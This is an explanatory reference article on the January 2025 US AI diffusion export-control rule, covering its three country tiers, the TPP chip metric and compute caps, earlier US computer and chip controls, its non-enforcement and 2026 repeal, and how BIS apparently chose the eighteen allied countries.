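# The three country tiers and compute caps of the January 2025 US AI diffusion rule

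## What the rule controlled and how it measured chips

The AI diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a US regulation that required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule exempted buyers in eighteen allied countries from most of the license requirement and capped the computing power that most other countries could receive through 2027. It kept the existing strict controls on China, Russia and other states under a US arms embargo. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS repealed most of it on 19 November 2026.

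### Export licensing in outline

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as summarized in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress. The EAR include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology in which each entry has a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. Paragraph "a" of each entry covers the most powerful items, and paragraph "b" covers a band of weaker ones. Some products belong mainly to another entry, for instance because they encrypt data, and a "z" in their code shows that they also meet the limits for advanced chips.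 The diffusion rule controlled chips at or above the 3A090.a limits and the computers and boards built around them.

Whether an exporter needs a license to sell a listed item depends on the item's entry on the list, the destination, the buyer and sometimes the use. An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS, and the regulations usually state BIS's starting position. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the application unless it finds a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial, it is expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. A license exception lets an exporter who meets certain conditions ship without applying.

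These requirements still apply once the goods are abroad, both to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a single country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software, even if those goods have never been in the United States. This provision is very important for AI chips because factories in Taiwan produce most of the advanced processors that Nvidia and other US companies design. The diffusion rule extended the foreign direct product rule's coverage of controlled chips to every destination in the world.

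### Why BIS turned to large quantities

BIS had restricted AI chip exports since October 2022, first to China and then to more countries, because it judged that a hostile military or intelligence service could use even a small number of advanced chips. The diffusion rule addressed another danger, the spread of the most capable AI models.

Drawing on US government threat assessments, BIS argued that advanced models could lower the barriers to making weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. Training such a model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, because an algorithm must adjust the model's parameters as it processes enormous amounts of data. Leading developers had increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and they planned clusters many times larger by 2030. Limiting large quantities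 of chips would therefore limit who could train a frontier model. Smaller orders could go ahead because a few hundred chips were not enough to train one.

BIS applied the rule worldwide because it was concerned about diversion. Press and other public reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. A license requirement for every destination would let BIS see where large numbers of chips were going and who owned them, and attach conditions even to low-risk sales. BIS also saw drawbacks to overly strict controls. US developers might need to build clusters abroad, and foreign companies might find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss. BIS therefore included the exceptions and approvals that make up most of the rule's text.

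The rule focused on where chips were located and less on who used them remotely. BIS imposed no new restriction on people abroad who reach a model through an app or a programming interface. Renting the chips themselves was harder to control because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, recounts. The diffusion rule therefore placed conditions on the chips' owners. For example, a buyer in an allied country had to certify that, without BIS's authorization, it would not rent outsiders enough capacity to train a frontier model.

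### The worldwide license requirement and the three groups of countries

The central provision was a new paragraph in the EAR, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which required a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips "to or within any destination worldwide". The weaker chips of 3A090.b kept their older requirement, which applied only to certain groups of countries. BIS then divided the world into three for the purpose of exceptions and license reviews:

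- Eighteen allies, which BIS selected for their safeguards against diversion and their shared security interests: ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), five Asia-Pacific partners (Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan), and Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom. The United States was on the same list. Companies there could generally obtain chips without a license once they had certified that they would follow the rule's conditions.
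- Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. BIS made no change to the strict rules for these destinations.
- Every other country. Small orders needed only a notice to BIS. Larger ones needed a license and counted toward a fixed allocation for the country, unless the buyer had won advance approval as a validated end user.

The allied exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located. A firm in Germany, for example, could not use the exemption if the firm or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the listed countries.

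Most discussion of the rule calls these groups Tier 1, Tier 3 and Tier 2, in the order above, but the regulation does not number them. It refers to "paragraph (a) to supplement no. 5 to part 740" for the allies and to Country Group D:5 and Macau for the embargoed states, and it defines the remaining countries by their absence from both lists. The tier labels come from commentary, such as the description of a "three-tier" framework by Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions and trade risks. BIS later used the word too, when it disowned the rule in May 2025 and complained that it had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

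### Total processing performance

The chip thresholds and the country caps use the same unit, total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the technical notes to entry 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The basic step in a neural network's arithmetic is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. MacTOPS is the number of these steps, in trillions per second, that a chip could perform at its theoretical peak. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. As a result, 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the trillions of operations per second listed on a chip's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, its value is the sum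 of theirs.

Multiplying by bit length puts performance at different levels of precision on one scale. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

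The notes require the figure for dense matrices, in which the chip processes every number. Nvidia's data sheets often highlight the figure for sparse matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros. That figure is twice as high, and people often put it into the formula by mistake, which doubles the TPP.

A chip falls under 3A090.a if it meets either of two tests:

1. its TPP is 4,800 or more; or
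2. its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimeters, counting only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The rule includes this second test because a buyer who cannot get large chips might order more small ones that are just as advanced. The test applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centers, so the entry does not cover a gaming chip with a TPP below 4,800.

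Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, a little above the first threshold. The 8-bit figure of 624 trillion gives the same TPP. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 6.0, which narrowly meets the second test as well. The H100, its 2022 successor, performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits in the version for large servers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Its area is 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. The L4, a small Nvidia data-center card, has a TPP of only about 1,940, but its chip measures just 294 square millimeters. Its density is therefore about 6.6, and it is controlled under the second test.

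### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Dividing a TPP total by the TPP of one H100, about 15,800, converts it to H100-equivalents. The cap of 790 million TPP on each Tier 2 country comes to 50,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion uses the large-server version of the chip. Nvidia also sold a slower H100 on a plug-in card, with a TPP of about 12,100, so a shipment of "H100s" could count for less than its number of chips suggests.

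The table shows this measure for five Nvidia chips, along with their memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. The inputs are rounded from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
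| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

The TPP formula does not include memory, and the last column shows how much this can matter. The H200 has the same computing power, and so the same TPP, as the H100, but its memory is over 40 percent faster. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's TPP and falls below the 3A090 thresholds, yet its memory is also faster than the H100's. A chip generating text repeatedly fetches the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed is often the bottleneck. TPP is therefore a better guide to a chip's usefulness for training than for running a finished model.

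The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has addressed memory through other rules. In December 2024 it placed separate controls on high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the review of some chip sales to China, combined a total processing performance (TPP) limit of 21,000 with a memory-bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, and the B200 exceeds both.

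The formula also leaves out networking. Large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips themselves. The 2022 version of entry 3A090 included a test of a chip's connection speed, but BIS dropped it in 2023. A national total in TPP is the same whether 50,000 chips are in one building or fifty, although the single site is far better suited to training one large model. The caps added up chips across a country, which did not match BIS's argument about clusters. They would have counted chips in hospitals and banks the same as those in a training center, except for orders small enough not to need a license.

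### The companion control on model weights

The rule also created entry 4E091 for model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. It required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but published weights needed none. About 29,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would take 100 days to perform 10^26 operations.

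### Dates and present legal status

The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. It was an interim final rule, meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it into effect first and invited comments afterward. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and some requirements for validated data centers had a compliance date of 15 January 2026. But companies that were ready could use the new license exceptions and authorizations immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

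On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department said in a press release that the rule was "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and that enforcement staff had instructions not to enforce it. But a press release cannot amend the Code of Federal Regulations, and the rule remained there for another eighteen months. GAO noticed that the department had issued two versions of the release, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process. BIS first tried to complete it by sending a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew that rule in mid-March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that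 the department had to submit to Congress.

On 8 June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still contained both the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. The diffusion rule had moved the stronger chips into the worldwide paragraph, leaving only the weaker 3A090.b chips under the separate requirement for particular country groups. So the license requirement in that section for sending an H100 to China rested on a provision that the Commerce Department had publicly disowned. BIS nevertheless licensed chip sales to China throughout, and a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty over which parts of the rule still applied.

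The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repealed the diffusion rule. It removed the worldwide license requirement and stated that the diffusion rule had never been enforced. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, lists the other deletions section by section, including the list of eighteen allies, the country caps, the exceptions for allied buyers and for small orders, the framework for validated data centers, and entry 4E091. Copies of the regulations from before 19 November 2026, including those from summer 2026, still contain these provisions, but they are no longer law.

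Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule, the license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Entry 3A090 and TPP, which both predate the diffusion rule, also remain in use.

The November rule replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier license requirements for particular country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports. Poland, which the diffusion rule had capped, is in none of these groups, so a Polish company can again buy H100s without a license unless a restriction on the particular user or use applies. The new rule also covers rented computing, requiring a license for chips going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760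 H100-equivalents, to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS counts that total per data center and adds together sites that a network joins into one system, which is closer to measuring a cluster than the country caps were. The November rule is also an interim final rule, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

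## Country groups and chip licenses before 2025

Starting in 1996, US export controls on supercomputers ranked countries by risk and limited the computing power they could buy, as the diffusion rule later did. The AI chip controls of 2022 to 2024 also sorted countries, using lists that BIS had mostly drawn up for other purposes, but did not limit how many chips a country could receive.

### The Computer Tiers

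President Clinton announced a reform of computer export controls in October 1995, and the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, put it into effect on 22 January 1996. The bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) placed every country in one of four "Computer Tiers". An exporter could ship a computer without an individual license if its performance was within the limit for the destination's tier. Regulators measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from the design of a machine's processors.

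| Computer Tier | Typical members in 1996 | Most powerful machine allowed without an individual license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Turkey, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | Poland, Hungary, South Korea, Taiwan, South Africa, much of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the Middle East | 2,000 MTOPS, or 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Sales generally denied |

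The limits came from a review of the market and military uses. The bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, so withholding them from civilian buyers in Computer Tier 3 would achieve little. It set the Computer Tier 2 limit at 10,000 MTOPS because it had found that machines at or above that level had a significant number of strategic applications. For Syria, the license requirement began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of Intel's 386, a personal-computer processor from 1985.

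The 1996 ranking only partly matches the 2025 one. South Korea and Taiwan moved from the second tier in 1996 to the group of eighteen favored allies in 2025. Mexico, Turkey and Switzerland had unlimited access in 1996 but faced a cap in 2025. Poland was in the second tier both times.

One of the stated aims in 1996 was to let the government track sales around the world. Exporters had to keep a record of every computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more, including its buyer, performance and intended use. In November 1997, Congress added requirements for machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to Computer Tier 3. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department, and any of five agencies could force a license application by objecting within ten days. Officials also had to visit the machines after delivery. Licensing volume was small by the standards of AI chips. According to *High Performance Computers*,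 a Commerce Department report on the 1998 controls, the department approved 75 licenses worth $59.2 million in fiscal year 1998 and denied six.

### How the limits rose

Computers improved so quickly that the limits soon covered ordinary business machines. In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months. The department's report *High Performance Computers* (2002) records two rounds of increases. The first, announced in August 2000, raised the Computer Tier 2 limit from 33,000 to 45,000 MTOPS and the civilian limit for Computer Tier 3 from 20,000 to 28,000. The second, in January 2001, raised the Computer Tier 3 limit to 85,000 and abolished Computer Tier 2.

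The Bureau of Export Administration moved the Computer Tier 2 countries into Computer Tier 1, which had no performance limit. Its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) said that the Tier 2 countries "do not pose proliferation or security threats to the United States". It justified the higher limit for Computer Tier 3 by pointing out that buyers could reach high performance by clustering smaller computers, which needed no license.

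The whole system was weak against clustering because it limited the performance of each machine but not the number of machines. Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. When President Bush raised the Computer Tier 3 limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, the State Department argued that clustering had made it impossible to control high-performance computers effectively. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes both positions and calculates that the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993.

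GAO criticized the latest increase. The administration had told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS, but GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was producing them. It also reported that the United States had been unable to monitor how buyers in countries such as China used many of the computers they had received. The effort to track sales had therefore had limited success, despite exporters' extensive paperwork.

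In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, a specialized design common in supercomputers at the time, and by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second, and the new control level was 0.75. MTOPS had also counted operations on shorter numbers. Cheap processors performed many of these, and BIS said that counting them overstated the processors' value for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two.

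AI chips mostly compute with numbers shorter than 64 bits, so adjusted peak performance is a poor measure of them. BIS later adopted total processing performance (TPP) for these chips instead.

The 2006 rule also removed the references to Computer Tier 4, whose members already faced embargoes or antiterrorism controls, and moved Bulgaria from Computer Tier 3 to Computer Tier 1. BIS cited Bulgaria's NATO membership and its success in strengthening its export controls. Estonia and Lithuania had moved up in earlier revisions.

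The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the part of the EAR on license exceptions, still listed two of the four computer tiers, Computer Tiers 1 and 3, in § 740.7 in December 2025. The exception in that section covers computers of any performance for Computer Tier 1, which now includes Poland, Brazil, Malaysia and most of Africa. It covers no computers for Computer Tier 3, which includes China, India, Israel and the Gulf states, although it lets exporters share some computer technology with citizens of those countries. These computer tiers are unrelated to Tiers 1, 2 and 3 in commentary on the diffusion rule.

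### October 2022: controls on China

In October 2022, BIS created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send China the chips and computers they covered. It soon extended the requirement to Macau. The October rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and support for Chinese supercomputers. BIS wanted to slow China's military modernization and surveillance of its own population, and it argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design and operate weapons.

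BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments. It later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer components.

The rule had two gaps. The first version of 3A090 applied only to chips with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but otherwise similar computing power. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by removing the connection test. The second gap was that a distributor in Dubai or Hanoi could buy A100s without a license and resell them to China. The resale would have been illegal, but BIS had no license application to review before the chips left.

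### October 2023: licenses by country group

The October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November, extended the license requirement to every destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in Country Group A:5 or A:6. BIS added these countries because they posed a heightened risk of diversion to China, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*.

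The country groups are tables in a supplement to part 740, and BIS uses them for many kinds of goods. Each D group lists countries that raise a particular concern, and a country can be in several. Groups A:5 and A:6 list trusted partners that qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets exporters send them many sensitive goods without a license. The exception is broader for A:5 than for A:6.

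The next table shows how the rule treated the most powerful data-center chips, those at or above the 3A090.a limits.

| Country group | Reason for the group | Typical members | License for data-center chips from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security | Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Mongolia | Required, presumption of approval |
| D:4 | Missile technology | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Pakistan | Required, presumption of approval |
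| D:5, with Macau | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Required, presumption of denial |
| A:5 | Close allies and partners | Poland, Germany, Japan, India | Not required |
| A:6 | Other partners | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan | Not required |
| None of these | | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | Not required |

Two rules applied to countries that appear in more than one row. The D:5 policy overrode the presumption of approval, so China, which is also in D:1 and D:4, faced a presumption of denial. Membership in A:5 or A:6 removed the license requirement. Israel is the only country in the December 2025 tables that benefits from this second rule, because it is in both D:4 and A:6.

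Under the rule, licensing also depended on who owned the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau faced a presumption of denial even if it was located in a country such as Vietnam. For certain uses, such companies needed a license anywhere in the world. BIS decided case by case on applications for weaker chips and for chips not meant for data centers, even when the destination was China.

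Judging by the 2025 tables, chip exports to about 45 countries and territories needed licenses under this scheme. The country groups were only loosely related to AI. Group D:4 is based on missile concerns, and it includes the Gulf states, which were planning some of the largest data centers outside the United States and China. Malaysia, another fast-growing data center market, was in none of the groups.

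### Three destinations

An exporter selling H100s in late 2023 had to check whether the destination was in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, then whether it was in A:5 or A:6, and finally who owned the buyer. The answers for local companies with no foreign parent in the United Arab Emirates, India and Poland show how much the diffusion rule changed.

The United Arab Emirates is in country group D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6. A company there could buy H100s without a license under the 2022 rule, but from November 2023 it needed one for an order of any size. BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of approval, and no rule limited the country's total purchases. In January 2025, the diffusion rule began requiring only a notice for small orders but counted large ones toward a national cap of 790 million TPP.

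India is in Country Group A:5 and in none of the D groups, so the AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not require a license for exports there. The older computer controls still placed India in Computer Tier 3, so an exporter selling it a large enough server had to find another exception or apply for a license. The diffusion rule left India off the list of eighteen allies and replaced its unlimited access under the chip rules with the same cap as the United Arab Emirates.

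Poland is in Country Group A:5 and in no D group. As a member of Computer Tier 1, it could receive computers of any performance under § 740.7. A Polish company could have bought 50,000 H100s in 2024 without applying for a license under either system. Under the January 2025 rule, an order of that size would have used up Poland's cap through 2027.

The January 2025 rule changed much more for Poland and India than for the United Arab Emirates, which already had to apply for licenses. It also divided Country Group A:5, with Germany and Japan keeping their access to chips in exchange for certifications while Poland, Austria, Portugal and Switzerland became subject to caps.

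### The April 2024 corrections

In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected errors in the October 2023 rule and clarified parts of it. It rewrote some license review policies so that each type of destination and buyer had its own paragraph. It also split an exception for less sensitive chips into two parts, only one of which required advance notice to the bureau.

It also fixed a mistake in the October 2023 rule. Under the older controls, powerful computers needed a license or an exception for every country except Canada. For computers containing advanced AI chips, the October 2023 rule had accidentally replaced this requirement with the narrower D-group requirement. This relaxed controls for many destinations on the computers the rule was meant to restrict, so BIS restored the older requirement alongside the new one.

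### Validated data centers

Under the 2023 rule, suppliers needed licenses to cover every delivery of advanced chips to a data center in a D:1 or D:4 country, and these deliveries could continue for years. In October 2024, BIS extended its validated end user (VEU) program to let data centers qualify once instead. Until then, the program had let approved companies in China and India receive specified goods without a license for each shipment. The new authorization was open to data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except D:5 countries.

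BIS said in the Federal Register (2024) that approving data centers in advance would make chip deliveries quicker and more predictable. It had concluded that some data centers in the restricted countries were secure enough to be trusted with the chips, and it said that advanced AI could improve health care and education despite its dangers.

To apply, a company had to list its current and potential customers, disclose its dealings with organizations on US restricted lists, and describe its physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chain. Its national government had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be used safely. A committee with members from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then reviewed the application.

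BIS approved a data center by issuing a letter that named the permitted goods and set conditions, which could include inspections by US officials and limits on the computing power sold to customers of concern. Twice a year, the data center had to report its chip inventory, how it used the chips and who its customers were. The program set no general limit on quantity, and BIS expected about ten applications. Three months later, the diffusion rule split the program into a Universal VEU for companies from the allied countries and a National VEU for single countries.

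### Sales outside the license system

At the end of 2024, the controls still did not cover trade with countries that were in none of the relevant D groups, or that A:5 or A:6 exempted. Companies there could buy any number of advanced chips without a license under the AI chip rules, unless a separate restriction applied because the buyer had a parent company from China or another D:5 country, or because the chips were for a prohibited use. BIS's stated purpose in 2022 was to keep chips from China's military, and this trade was a problem for that purpose only if the chips were resold or rented to Chinese users. It became a larger problem once BIS also wanted to influence where companies trained the most capable models, since a company could build a frontier-scale cluster in Malaysia or Brazil without telling BIS.

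Before 2025, US chip controls set no limit on the total computing power a country could import. In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that entries 3A090 and 4A090 controlled items by the performance of a single chip, whereas the older computer controls added up the chips within a machine. Neither measure added up machines across a data center, a company or a country. BIS could see the quantities in each license application for the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam, but it had no ceiling to compare them with, and it usually received no applications for Poland or India. The 1996 system had at least required exporters to keep special records of powerful computers sold to any country, including close allies.

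## How the eighteen Tier 1 allies were chosen

To decide which countries would keep nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, BIS wrote a new list instead of reusing Country Group A:5, its existing list of close partners, which was about twice as long. BIS named two criteria for the new list but published no assessment of any country, so outsiders have had to infer most of the reasoning from the list itself.

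### The list and its two criteria

Ten of the eighteen allies are members of the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom belong to NATO but not to the EU. The other five are in the Asia-Pacific region: Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.

The legal list, in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the EAR, had a nineteenth entry, the United States, because BIS used the list to check where a buyer or its parent company had its headquarters as well as where exports were going. Without that entry, a Microsoft data center in Dublin would have failed the headquarters check even though Ireland was on the list.

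The Bureau of Industry and Security called the eighteen Tier 1 allies low-risk destinations that met two criteria. First, each government had "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies". Second, each had "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" in ways that advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

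An outsider could try to check the first criterion by asking whether a country licenses reexports, inspects shipments and prosecutes smugglers. The second is much vaguer and could refer to the size of a country's AI industry, its firms' links with the military, or its government's foreign policy. BIS published no scores or thresholds for either criterion, and no procedure for countries to apply to join. Data centers seeking validation had to answer a long list of questions about their security and customers, but governments had no equivalent.

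### What officials said about the choice

When officials released the rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters on a 13 January call that it would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in America or in the jurisdictions of its closest allies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. Taiwan News reported that another official described the eighteen as countries with sound technology protection systems and technology ecosystems, which only restates the two criteria.

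The most specific account comes secondhand from Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He had asked government officials how a country got onto the list. In a podcast that day, CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), he said they had told him that being a close ally was not enough, and that a country also needed a history of trusted cooperation on sensitive technologies and a record of limiting smuggling. Allen added that the chosen countries were aligned with the United States in its technology competition with China.

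At a public event the next day, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, defended the rule's overall design but gave no reasons for the choice of countries (CSIS transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*). Three months later Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, argued only that the United States and its allies had a great advantage in computing power and should be careful where they sent it (Combs 2025, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*).

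Poland's embassy asked for the rationale behind the country's classification, according to the Polish Press Agency report *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, later told Reuters that the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason. His account is consistent with BIS having made no detailed assessment of Poland, or having made one that relied on intelligence it did not want to share.

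### How well other groupings predict the list

Another way to look for unstated criteria is to compare Tier 1 with existing groups such as the EU. The European Parliament's briefing note *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the seventeen EU members that BIS left out of Tier 1. Eleven are in central and eastern Europe: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The others are Portugal, Greece, Malta, Cyprus, Austria and Luxembourg.

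The table treats each grouping as a guess at BIS's method, under which every member should be in Tier 1 and every other country should be out. It ignores the United States. Some of the groupings need a brief introduction:

- The four export control regimes are the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Their members coordinate controls on arms, dual-use goods and the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction.
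- CoCom was the Western committee that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.
- The Five Eyes are the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence closely. The Fourteen Eyes are a wider group for signals intelligence that became publicly known through documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It adds Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

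| Grouping | Members that were not in Tier 1 | Tier 1 allies that are not members |
|---|---|---|
| Country Group A:5 | 20: Argentina, Iceland, India, Switzerland, Turkey and all the excluded EU members except Cyprus and Malta | 1: Taiwan |
| All four export control regimes | 12: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine | 1: Taiwan |
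| NATO | 19: Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Turkey and all the excluded EU members except Austria, Cyprus and Malta | 6: Australia, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan |
| European Union | 17, named above | 8: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, United Kingdom |
| CoCom | 4: Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal, Turkey | 6: Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan |
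| Five Eyes | None | 14: all except Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom |
| Fourteen Eyes | None | 5: Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Major chip powers (Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan) | None | 14: all the others |

Seventeen of the eighteen allies are in Country Group A:5 and belong to all four export control regimes. Taiwan is not in A:5 or any of the regimes, but most governments do not recognize it as a state, so its absence from the regimes is weak evidence about its export controls. BIS therefore seems to have required something close to A:5 standing, but it left many countries with that standing off the list.

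Within the EU, Tier 1 status matches the date of accession fairly well. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute, notes that BIS left out every country that joined in 2004 or later. Of the fourteen older members, only Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal were missing. This pattern fits what officials told Allen about a history of trusted cooperation, because most of the newer members were in the Soviet bloc until about 1990 and were therefore targets of CoCom's controls. But BIS also chose Finland, Sweden and Ireland, which had stayed outside CoCom.

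Analysts have mostly explained the list as a mixture of groups. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, describes it as the Five Eyes, major partners in the AI supply chain and close NATO allies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas, gives almost the same three groups and is also the source of the four chip powers in the table. BIS chose twelve of the 31 other NATO members, and neither paper gives a test of closeness that would explain why Spain was included and Portugal was not. Ireland does not fit, because it is militarily neutral and outside NATO. Harithas reports that it has one of the larger pipelines of planned AI data centers in Tier 1, which may have counted under the second criterion.

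The Fourteen Eyes and the four chip powers together include sixteen of the eighteen allies, missing only Finland and Ireland, and no country outside Tier 1. They fit much better than any single grouping except perhaps the Fourteen Eyes alone. The fit is still weak evidence about BIS's method, because anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that fits, and countries that share intelligence with the United States tend to have the other qualities BIS was looking for.

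### Taiwan, Singapore and Israel

Taiwan, Singapore and Israel were all in Country Group A:6, one step below A:5. BIS put Taiwan in Tier 1 and the other two in Tier 2.

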